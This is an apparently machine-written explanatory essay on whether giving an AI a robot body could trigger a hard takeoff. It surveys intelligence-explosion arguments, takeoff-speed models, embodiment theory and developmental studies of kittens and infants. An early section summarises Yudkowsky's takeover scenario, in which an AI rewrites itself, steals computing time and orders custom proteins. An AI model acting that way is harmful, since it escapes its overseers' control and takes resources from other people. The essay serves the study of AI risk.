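# Would giving an AI a robot body, on a treadmill or on wheels, trigger a hard takeoff?

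## The question and the argument behind it

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for people to respond. In most accounts, this happens entirely inside computers, as software writes better software. A less common idea is that giving an AI a body would trigger it. Researchers call a system embodied if it has sensors and moving parts, so that its own actions change what it senses next. On this view, an embodied AI would learn things from the physical world that no amount of text could teach it, and would then begin to improve past human ability.

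The treadmill and wheels in the question recall an old internet puzzle about whether a jumbo jet can take off from a conveyor belt as long as a runway, if the belt runs backward exactly as fast as the wheels roll forward. In practice it can. A car in the same position would go nowhere, because its engine pushes through its wheels. A jet engine pushes against the air, so the belt only makes the wheels spin faster while the plane moves forward. Many people who answer "no" mistakenly assume that the wheels drive the plane. Answering the AI question likewise requires identifying what drives improvement in AI and whether bodily movement would affect it.

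No researcher appears to have published the literal claim that an AI on a treadmill would take off, but some AI researchers defend the underlying idea that general intelligence cannot emerge in a system without a body. *Embodiment is Indispensable for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concedes that the answer depends on what AGI means. The essay's definition requires the AI to match or beat a human in every respect. This almost requires a body by definition, since people can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and a program without hands cannot. If an AI as good as a human remote worker already counts as AGI, it doesn't need a body. A hard takeoff is a fast one, and neither definition settles how fast anything would happen.

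### Machines that improve machines

Nearly every account of a hard takeoff relies on a self-improvement loop, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round of the work. The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The loop depends only on design work, and Good's argument includes nothing about legs or wheels.

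The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this as an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds the condition that no "defeaters" intervene, such as a war or a decision to stop. He thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, but he defines "soon" as within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect no hard takeoff.

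The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how it could fail, in which a 10 percent gain in one generation produces only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but they compound to a total of about 21 percent, which is too little for an explosion. If the returns hold up and each generation also runs faster, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, so an unlimited number of generations would fit within that time if physics allowed it. As Chalmers says, physics does not, but he sees little reason to think that human minds are near the limit.

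Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the difference between fizzling and exploding with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster. The difference comes entirely from the waiting time within each round.

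Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he intends no argument by analogy. But when a process feeds on its own output, its growth depends on both the return on each round and the length of the round. The standard hard-takeoff story is fast because physical work comes as late as possible. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI first rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, because those steps need no new chip factories. It turns to physical work only once it is far ahead, when it orders custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within days.

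### How fast is hard?

Writers differ on how fast a takeoff must be to count as hard. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom models the speed as the effort put into making the system smarter divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls "recalcitrance". A takeoff is therefore fast if effort rises sharply or resistance collapses. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes a hard takeoff as taking "minutes, days, or months" and a soft one as taking years or decades. The practical concern is whether anyone has time to react, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that challenges could arrive much faster than human institutions can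 deliberate.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argues for an abrupt takeoff by comparing two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m the rate of return. One who reinvests it gets dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites itself is like the second investor. Yudkowsky argues that its progress should either peter out quickly or run away, and that only a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans. A reader's comment under the essay fairly objects that m can take any value. At 3 percent a year the curve doubles every 23 years, while doubling every month requires an m of about 8.3 per year. Both curves are exponential but only the second is a hard takeoff, so the equation can't replace an estimate of m.

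Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a smoother path because he thinks a weaker AI usually comes before a stronger one and already changes the world. He defines takeoff speed by economic growth, and AI Impacts sets his definition beside Bostrom's classes. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could therefore mean growth of about 19 percent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

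The most detailed numbers come from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If humans did all the research and investment, it would grow roughly threefold a year and reach the required level in about eight years. When AI takes over part of the research, his simulation gives about five years. When Davidson also varies the uncertain inputs, the median falls to about three years, with a tenth of the outcomes under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

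Davidson expects the step from there to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. So a takeoff can be gradual at every point and still end very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's model has a gap on the question of robot bodies, though, because it counts software and computing power as inputs to AI progress but leaves out data and environments, which a body would supply.

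### What a body would have to supply

Feedback is information about the results of a system's own actions that the system can learn from. A robot that reaches for a cup and misses gets feedback, and so does a program that runs its own code and reads the error message. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that AI needs a kind of feedback that only a body can collect.

Readers of *Hard Takeoff* argued about this in 2008. One accused Yudkowsky of expecting an AI to sit in a cellar, think, and take over the world, when in reality it would have to test its hypotheses the way physicists do at a particle collider. Others replied that machines for handling objects and gathering sense data already exist, and that people overestimate how much observation an able AI would need. Nobody had data. The critic saw the need for physical testing as a reason to doubt a hard takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*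 likewise names reliance on real-world feedback, which has to play out in real time, as one possible cause of a *soft* takeoff. The treadmill idea instead assumes that contact with the physical world would speed up a takeoff.

The argument works only if a shortage of bodily feedback limits the speed of the whole process, because adding more of an input that is already plentiful changes little. There is some reason to doubt that AI research is short of physical feedback. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that a computer can test a better AI researcher from start to finish, whereas a better robotics researcher has to wait for expensive trials in the real world.

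Motor skill, which is competence at controlling one particular body, is also distinct from general ability, which is competence across many kinds of task, including research and engineering. Motor skill can be very narrow. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported on robots that could run, dance and do backflips, while many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Improvement at one kind of task from training on another is called transfer. If there is so little transfer from one movement to another, we can't assume there is any from movement to designing computer chips.

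Chalmers argues that an explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, one whose growth makes a system better at creating systems with even more of it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Other capacities explode only if they grow along with a self-amplifying one. Walking does not look self-amplifying, since a robot that walks better is not better at designing robots that walk. Movement could therefore matter to a takeoff only by improving a self-amplifying ability.

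A stronger version of the proposal relies on an overhang, a stock of unused ability that one missing ingredient could release at once. Yudkowsky's example in *Hard Takeoff* is computer hardware that has advanced far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to think with it. In the embodied version, a model that has read most of what people have written would hold a great deal of knowledge it could not yet use, and a little physical experience would connect it all. Bostrom similarly argues that if one key insight long eludes programmers, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it once they find that insight. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the assumption of a single missing piece "grossly implausible", because intelligence has many sides and AI research has advanced steadily. This objection gives reason to doubt the overhang argument but does not refute it. Experiments can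 look for signs that a body is the missing piece, because a jump that large would be hard to miss.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the case for a takeoff on legs or wheels comes to this:

1. An AI without a body lacks feedback that it needs.
2. Feedback from movement raises general ability, and not motor skill alone.
3. That feedback arrives fast enough, and its benefits do not fade.
4. The gain makes AI better at improving AI, or at building more machines, so that each round speeds up the next.

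The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, but the consequences depend on which one. If text, code and simulated worlds already give an AI all the feedback it needs, a hard takeoff might still happen, but the robot body would have almost nothing to do with it. If a body does provide missing feedback, but that feedback teaches only balance and grip, the result would be a commercially valuable robot that walks very well but does not surpass its makers at research.

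A single large gain in general ability would not be enough to trigger a hard takeoff either. If an AI became 30 percent more capable after its first month on wheels, the process would stop there unless the AI could use the gain to build a better AI or more robots. Building robots is a separate route because it could speed up the gathering of experience, and physical production generally, even if no individual machine became smarter.

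If superintelligence means a 100-fold gain in ability, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration, and each round of improvement adds 10 percent, reaching it takes 49 rounds. At one day per round, that is seven weeks, which is a hard takeoff by the LessWrong wiki's definition but too slow for Bostrom's fast class of minutes to days. At six months per round, a brisk schedule for building a machine, testing it and learning from the results, it is more than 24 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a robotics writer named Lee gives a practical reason to expect longer rounds. He says things in the physical world always take longer than people expect, and his example is a machine as simple as the Starship delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries lunch to people at four miles an hour.

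The more an AI depends on physical experience, the more of each round it spends waiting for the physical world, so evidence for the first premise tends to count against the third. A defender of the argument could reply that many robots could practice at once and pool what they learn, that a simulation could run faster than real time, or that an overhang could let a small amount of experience produce very large gains.

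## What counts as a body, and whether intelligence needs one

The argument's first premise is that an AI without a body lacks feedback it needs. Testing that premise requires a definition of a body, and researchers disagree on one. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define an embodied system as one that learns and acts in the physical world. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, also include systems in virtual environments, if they sense and act there much as a person does in the real world. By this second definition, an AI that plays a character in a detailed enough video game has a body.

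It is more useful to sort systems by what their own actions can change, because feedback consists of exactly those changes. This gives five grades of embodiment:

| Grade | Example | What its actions can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A language model that answers questions | What a person types next |
| Software tools | A language model that writes and runs code | Files, programs, error messages |
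| Simulated body | A virtual robot in a physics program | Its position, and objects in a computed world |
| Real body that stays in place | A robot arm on a bench, or a humanoid on a treadmill | Forces, contacts and whatever lies within reach |
| Real body that travels | A delivery robot on wheels | All of these, and which places and objects it meets |

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage. If it only answers questions, it gets very little feedback of its own. With software tools it gets much more, because it can test and correct a program many times an hour. An AI without a body can therefore get plenty of feedback, but none from contact, weight or friction, and it can't go and look at something that nobody has recorded.

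The table's order does not rank systems by how much they can learn. A robot arm that handles a new object every minute may encounter more variety than a delivery robot that drives along the same corridor all year.

### A treadmill compared with wheels

When a robot walks on a treadmill at a steady belt speed, its legs carry the same loads as on firm, level ground, except that there is no headwind. But it faces the same wall and steps on the same belt for the whole session. A robot with four wheels has simpler mechanics because it hardly has to balance, yet within a few minutes it may encounter a doorsill, a wet floor, a dog and a chair that someone has moved.

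Information theory can measure this difference. Information gain is the fall in a learner's uncertainty after an observation. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, counted in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If θ is what the robot wants to know and x is what it observes, the expected gain is

H(θ) − E[H(θ | x)],

which is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward. An observation that the robot could have predicted exactly has a gain of zero.

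Suppose a robot is measuring how well a treadmill belt grips its feet, and each step gives one noisy reading. The typical error of a reading is as large as the robot's initial uncertainty, and both follow a normal distribution. After n steps, the robot has gained ½ log₂(1 + n) bits of information about the grip. It gains half a bit from the first step, one bit from three steps, and five bits from 1,023 steps. The sixth bit takes another 3,072 steps. If the robot instead moves on wheels, and each reading comes from a new surface whose grip is independent of the others, every reading gives half a bit. After 1,023 readings it has gained about 511 bits, roughly a hundred times as much as from the same number of steps on the belt.

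Real surfaces resemble one another, so the advantage of wheels is smaller than this. A robot on a treadmill can also learn more than a single number, including the delays in its own motors and how to recover from a shove, and an operator can change the speed and slope. But there is only so much to learn there, and once the robot has learned it, more walking adds little. A robot on wheels also gains little from more driving once it knows its building.

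Novelty alone doesn't teach a robot much. A screen full of static shows a new picture every instant, but no picture helps to predict the next one, so a robot could watch it all day and learn almost nothing. Information gain also doesn't measure usefulness. A robot could gain five hundred bits of real knowledge about floor coverings, but it is hard to see how they would help anyone design a better AI.

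Perlo and colleagues treat the advantage that movement gives robots in collecting data as a privacy problem. Virtual systems collect what reaches them through a screen or from fixed points such as security cameras, while a mobile robot can follow people around. They also say that a shortage of data has traditionally held back embodied AI, because training a robot takes large amounts of complicated information about the physical world. So far, robots have not had enough data for their own training, let alone a surplus to pass on to other kinds of AI.

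### Does meaning require a body?

People who say that AI needs a body may mean that its words have no meaning without one, that it cannot reach general ability without one, or that a body would help it learn. The argument for a takeoff depends on the second claim, or on a strong version of the third: that a body would help enormously and nothing cheaper would work as well. The claim about meaning has the longest history in philosophy but matters least to the takeoff argument.

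Its best-known modern form is in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols. An English speaker might manage it, as codebreakers do with dead languages, by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language. A program that only shuffles symbols by their shape is in that position, so any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

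Harnad proposes to build meaning up from the senses. The system first forms internal copies of the shapes that objects such as horses cast on the eye, which are enough to tell two horses apart. It then learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Names learned this way can be combined to define new ones, so someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence, without having seen one. On this account, only a basic vocabulary needs direct contact with the world. Most of that contact is through the eyes, so a fixed camera could supply much of it.

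Chalmers (2024) thoroughly defends the opposite view in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In an earlier version of the idea, the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man floating in empty space who sees and touches nothing but still knows that he exists.

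Chalmers then considers theories that would make such a being impossible because they hold that all thought depends on the senses, the body or physical action. In each case, the evidence favors a weaker theory, that only some thought does. He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive. He also accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp redness or know how to ride a bicycle. But if it could read and write, it could think about water or Barack Obama, because other people's use of those words would connect it to the real things.

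A takeoff doesn't depend on which of them is right. Harnad builds on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle assumes that the replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so he grants the machine full ability and denies only that it understands. A program that understood nothing in this sense could still design a working chip.

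### Does general ability require a body?

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that ability depends on a body. Brooks (1990) calls this the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. It holds that an intelligent system must connect its internal representations to the world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output do not count. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks again whenever it needs information does not need a stored description of the room, which goes out of date when someone moves a chair.

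Brooks had working robots as evidence. The first, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to find a direction. The next layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and the top layer steered toward distant places. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars that could chase moving objects without hitting them. Their whole control program fit on a chip with 256 logic gates. The robots show that getting around a room takes little intelligence. All three were in constant contact with the real world, but engineers had to add new layers to improve them.

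Brooks supports the hypothesis with the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, so humans have existed for only the last 0.07 percent of that history. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that moving, sensing and staying alive are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are fairly simple once a creature can do those things. He credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with a similar argument, that mobility, sharp vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence.

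Moravec is better known for the paradox named after him. It turned out to be easy to make computers do things that adults find hard, such as chess and algebra, but very hard to make them recognize objects and move among them, as any one-year-old can. The usual explanation is again evolutionary, that natural selection has worked on sight and movement for so long that people see and move without noticing the difficulty.

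These arguments show that bodily skill came first and is difficult, but not that reasoning depends on it. The time evolution took measures how difficult the task was for a process that cannot plan. Yudkowsky (2002) points out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that natural selection can build a complicated part only if every step is immediately useful, whereas an engineer can design several parts together for a later purpose. He concludes that AI development need not repeat human evolution.

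Brooks foresaw part of this objection. Someone might argue that symbols were the key invention, so AI could start with them and skip the first three billion years of evolution. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable reply in 1990, but it covered only what robots do, not mathematics or programming. Moravec's paradox is another problem for the premise. If abstract reasoning grew out of motor skill, machines should not have become good at reasoning while they were still so bad at moving.

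Tan and Jaiswal make the strongest claim, that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment. They agree that many individual abilities need no body, but argue that planning has to respect physical limits, since nobody can choose a route through a building without knowing the headroom and how much weight the floors will bear. They add that language leaves out most of reality. The statement that people can eat pork belly, for example, leaves out that the meat must be cooked and clean, and that the diner must have no allergy or religious objection to it. Physical limits do matter to planning, but a planner without a body can read about headroom and floor loads in the architect's drawings.

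Much of Tan and Jaiswal's case is about what would persuade researchers. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, they expect most careful researchers to withhold judgment until an AI has run a robot through uncontrolled daily life for a long time. They may well be right about that, but a system could start improving itself before it had convinced anybody, so this part of their case does not support the premise.

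Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is often cited in these arguments in support of embodiment. In a 2022 passage that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that language models have "no stable body or abiding world" and that their common sense is therefore shallow. For a debate in March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness listed LeCun on the side arguing that language models need sensory grounding, and Chalmers on the other.

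But LeCun wants to build a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next and what would follow from a given action. Tan and Jaiswal, who would have welcomed his support, note that he writes almost nothing about embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI in his papers on world models. A system might learn much of such a model from recorded video. LeCun's position is an argument against learning from text alone, and it supports giving an AI cameras more clearly than giving it legs or wheels.

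Yudkowsky likewise thinks that an AI needs senses, but not necessarily human ones. He argues that past failures to build intelligence without senses don't alone show that senses were the missing part, because researchers had also failed to build intelligence that wasn't bipedal. In his theory, a sense matters because it recognizes the same thing under different appearances. For example, a chess pawn still looks like the same pawn when someone tips it, although the light reaching each point on the eye has changed.

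He suggests that an early AI should live in virtual environments and have senses designed for those environments. His three examples are senses for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a 100-by-100 Go board, and computer code. With a sense for code, an AI would perceive two differently written programs for the same calculation as the same program, much as people see the tipped pawn. The environments would have to share some features of real life, including uncertainty and events that continue while the AI is thinking. The proposal doesn't require a physical body, and the sense for code would help most with self-improvement.

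### Does a body help an AI learn?

The claim that a body helps with learning is the easiest to believe. Alan Turing considered it as early as 1948, when he imagined giving a machine television cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting it roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. He proposed starting instead with a brain that had hardly any body, and trying it on games, languages, code-breaking and mathematics.

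Two years later he was less certain. He thought it might be best to start with chess, or to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, and that people should try both. He did not worry about giving it legs, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown him that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

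*Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) calls a body valuable but not necessary, and gives examples of how one would help. Cyc, a hand-written database of common sense, contained more than a million logical statements and 14 definitions of "in", but still missed much of what the word means. A system with a body would have thousands of remembered cases to compare. Another example is giving. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may still have it. A programmer can add a rule for each exception but will never cover them all.

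Goertzel recommends what he calls "impure" embodiment, in which an AI has a body, talks to people and also takes in as much prepared knowledge as possible. He would prefer a robot with sensitive skin all over, a "digital Helen Keller", to the usual wheeled robot with a camera, sonar and bump sensors, because touch gives a creature its sense of where it ends and the world begins.

Goertzel says that learning to model one's own body is excellent practice for modeling one's own mind, which a system must do to improve itself. This could explain how movement might lead to a takeoff. But he offers no experiment to support it, and he adds that there are other ways to learn introspection and self-control. Rewriting and testing AI software looks like more direct preparation than learning to walk, because the AI practices on the kind of software it would have to improve.

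He also suspected that teaching an AI through conversation alone would be painfully slow, and he doubted that a system could pick up common sense from the internet, because it would need common sense to understand the text. That prediction has held up poorly, since language models learned common sense and how to understand text together, from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Comparing models with and without senses gives some evidence of how much the senses add. Chalmers reports that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), one that handled only text and one that also handled images, usually got the same or nearly the same scores on standardized tests such as law school exams. He also cites studies by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which a model trained only on text arranged colors internally in almost the same pattern as a model trained with images.

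Chalmers argues that we should expect this. Given a detailed enough description of every image, a sufficiently powerful model without vision should answer questions as well as one with vision, because both would have the same information. The comparison is a limited test of the premise, though, because looking at pictures is not the same as moving, and neither version of GPT-4 had a body. Law exams are also a task that reading prepares one for best. The results make it unlikely that sight alone would unlock much hidden ability, but action could still do something that pictures cannot. Studies of infants, animals and robots can test that directly.

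### What AI has done without a body

AI has done difficult intellectual work without a body, which is evidence that general ability doesn't require one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof, which they produced without needing to touch any fluid, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

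Results from AI agents without bodies also suggest that intelligence doesn't need one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's code changes. The model also scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, so the top score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

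These subjects suit an AI without a body. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet. The results therefore don't measure ability in plumbing or surgery. They also don't show that an AI can learn without images, since many current models train on both images and text. But a self-improvement loop would depend heavily on mathematics and programming, and in those fields the claim that general ability requires a body no longer seems defensible.

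A defender can reply that these models do depend on human bodies, because they learn from what people have written about experiences such as dropping cups, burning their hands and getting lost. Tan and Jaiswal argue, for example, that any explanation of why a banana's color means it is safe to eat ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of that color without harm. Chalmers agrees that models that learn from text have this kind of indirect grounding.

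The reply is correct, but it abandons the premise that an AI needs a body, because the AI only had to read what people with bodies wrote about eating bananas. If an AI can reach the frontier of mathematics using other people's experience, then a shortage of bodily feedback is not what holds it back there. The reply also weakens the idea of an overhang, because the models were already using what they had learned from text.

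A narrower claim survives, about things that nobody has written down. Some are skills, such as riding a bicycle, that people can perform but can't fully describe. Some are small facts that everyone knows but hardly anyone would think to record, such as Goertzel's example of how apple stems curve. Others are facts that no one has discovered yet. An AI that had used up what people already know about the physical world would need new observations, but it could get them from a laboratory instrument, a fixed camera or a person it paid to go and look. A robot body would matter to a takeoff only if it collected the missing information much faster or more cheaply than those alternatives.

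## What movement does for the minds of animals and children

The second premise is that feedback from movement raises general ability, not just motor skill. Psychologists tested a version of this long before anyone could try it on an AI, most famously in an experiment with kittens.

### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except during sessions in a lit carousel, which held two at a time. As one kitten walked, a linkage carried the other, which could not walk, through matching movements, so both saw much the same scene. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel for eight weeks. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had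 walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of it.

In stable surroundings, each movement an animal makes changes what it sees in a particular way, and Held thought the brain learns by pairing each change with the command to the muscles that caused it. A carried kitten sees the changes without giving the commands, so it has nothing to pair them with. If Held was right, watching the world can't replace acting in it, and an AI that learns from recorded video would be in the same position as the carried kitten.

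But Held's other experiments suggest that people learn only narrow things from movement. Adults who put on prisms that shift their view to one side misjudge where things are. Held's team found that people corrected the error if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair or if they controlled the wheelchair themselves. The researchers concluded that the feedback has to come from the behavior that needs correcting, which in this case was walking.

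Later work with kittens found that the learning was even narrower. Researchers let a kitten see through one eye while it walked and through the other while they carried it. The kitten then passed the cliff test only when it used the eye that had been open while it walked. In a separate experiment, kittens that had seen their own paws with only one eye could reach accurately only when they used that eye. If a skill doesn't transfer from one eye to the other in the same animal, we shouldn't expect it to spread to unrelated kinds of thinking.

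Other laboratories also had trouble repeating the carousel result. Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. In their study, some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race on a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to tell shallow from deep, while those that had similar light but nothing to hold their attention did not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises a different doubt, that Held and Hein's carried kittens may have seen depth but not yet learned how to move in response to it.

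Bermejo and colleagues separate three claims that people often confuse: that action helps perceptual learning, that it is a necessary cause of it, and that it is part of the learning itself. The toy-car result fits the first claim best. The kittens weren't passive, though, since they could turn their heads and choose what to look at. For an AI, the equivalent might be a camera it can aim, which is much cheaper than legs.

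### What changes when babies crawl

Most babies begin to get around on their own in the second half of their first year. In *Travel Broadens the Mind* (2000), Joseph Campos and colleagues reviewed the psychological changes that follow, and Anderson, Campos and colleagues updated the evidence in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013). They describe a "psychological revolution" in how babies use vision to guide movement, how they understand space, what they remember, and how they deal with other people.

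Babies who crawl are also older than babies who don't, so the changes might come from age alone. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* addresses this problem in four studies of babies' wariness of heights. Among babies of the same age, experience of moving around accounted for the wariness. Practice in a baby walker, a seat in a wheeled frame that a baby pushes along with its feet, also produced it. One infant with an orthopedic disability showed no wariness while he had no experience of moving himself.

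This is good evidence that movement causes the change, and here wheels did work. But wariness of a drop is closely tied to movement, because a baby that can't go anywhere has little use for it. The changes in memory are more general, and are probably the best support from infancy for the second premise. Even so, nearly every healthy baby goes through them on the way to ordinary childhood abilities.

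Infants get a lot of practice at walking. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants at free play and found that those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play a day would add up to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. New walkers went farther and faster than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which may be why infants who already crawl well start walking.

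The kind of practice matters too. Researchers had spent a century studying how infants walk along a straight, even path, but infants at play hardly ever walked like that. They moved in short bursts along winding routes, often too short or irregular to count as a regular gait. A treadmill removes this variety. Still, The Psychologist reported that infants' results on the standard straight-line test, done on a walking mat, matched how they walked at play, which was the first evidence that the test was valid.

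### Babies on treadmills and toddlers on wheels

Researchers put babies on treadmills well before engineers began training humanoid robots on them. Infants with Down syndrome learn to walk about a year later than other children on average. In *Treadmill training of infants with Down syndrome* (2001), Ulrich, Ulrich and colleagues randomly assigned 30 families to two groups once the infant could sit alone for 30 seconds. Both groups had ordinary physical therapy, and parents in one group also held their baby over a miniature motorized treadmill at home for eight minutes a day, five days a week, until the child could walk.

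The treadmill group walked with help 74 days sooner than the other group, and walked alone 101 days sooner. *Effects of Early Motor Interventions on Gross Motor and Locomotor Development* (Dumuids-Vernet, Provasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the average ages for walking alone as 19.9 and 23.9 months. That gap is closer to 120 days, presumably because the trial counted from the day each infant joined, while the ages count from birth. The belt moved at 0.2 meters a second, so a full session covered 96 meters. The whole program came to roughly 29 hours over about ten months, which is very little practice for a gain of more than three months.

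The gain in walking did not clearly extend to other movements. The two groups did not differ significantly in how soon the infants pulled themselves up to stand. Cochrane's *Treadmill interventions in children under six years of age* pooled seven studies, with 175 children in total, from the evidence available up to 2017. It found earlier walking among the 30 children with Down syndrome, but no clear benefit for 28 infants at moderate risk of delay. Treadmill training also brought no improvement in overall gross motor function (large movements such as sitting, standing and walking). The trials did not set out to test reasoning or language, so they can't rule out a mental benefit. But if treadmill training doesn't reliably improve a child's other movements, it seems unlikely to do much for the child's thinking.

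Powered wheelchairs test the premise more directly, because they let a toddler who can't walk or crawl drive over to things and look at them. *Effects of power wheelchairs on the development and function of young children* (Jones, McEwen and Neas, 2012) reports a small randomized trial with children who had severe motor impairments. RESNA (2017), a North American society for assistive technology, cites it as evidence that powered mobility affects children's language and thinking. The assessors did not know which children had wheelchairs, which is a strength, but the trial was a pilot and followed up too few of the children to meet the usual standard.

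In another study, 32 toddlers with an average age of just over two received powered mobility training. Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, report that the toddlers' scores for everyday social and mental skills rose gradually, and that the change became large enough to matter only after 8 to 16 weeks. Two-year-olds change a good deal in four months anyway, so the rise alone can't show that driving caused it. The children also became more independent in daily life, and their parents reported less stress. None of this is evidence of a jump in intelligence, though these are excellent reasons to give a child a wheelchair.

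### Children who hardly move

If movement were essential to general intelligence, children who have hardly moved should score far below others on intelligence tests. Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, provides something close to a natural experiment. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* explains that type I begins in the first six months of life and used to kill most patients in infancy. Children with type II learn to sit but never to walk, and those with type III learn to walk but later weaken.

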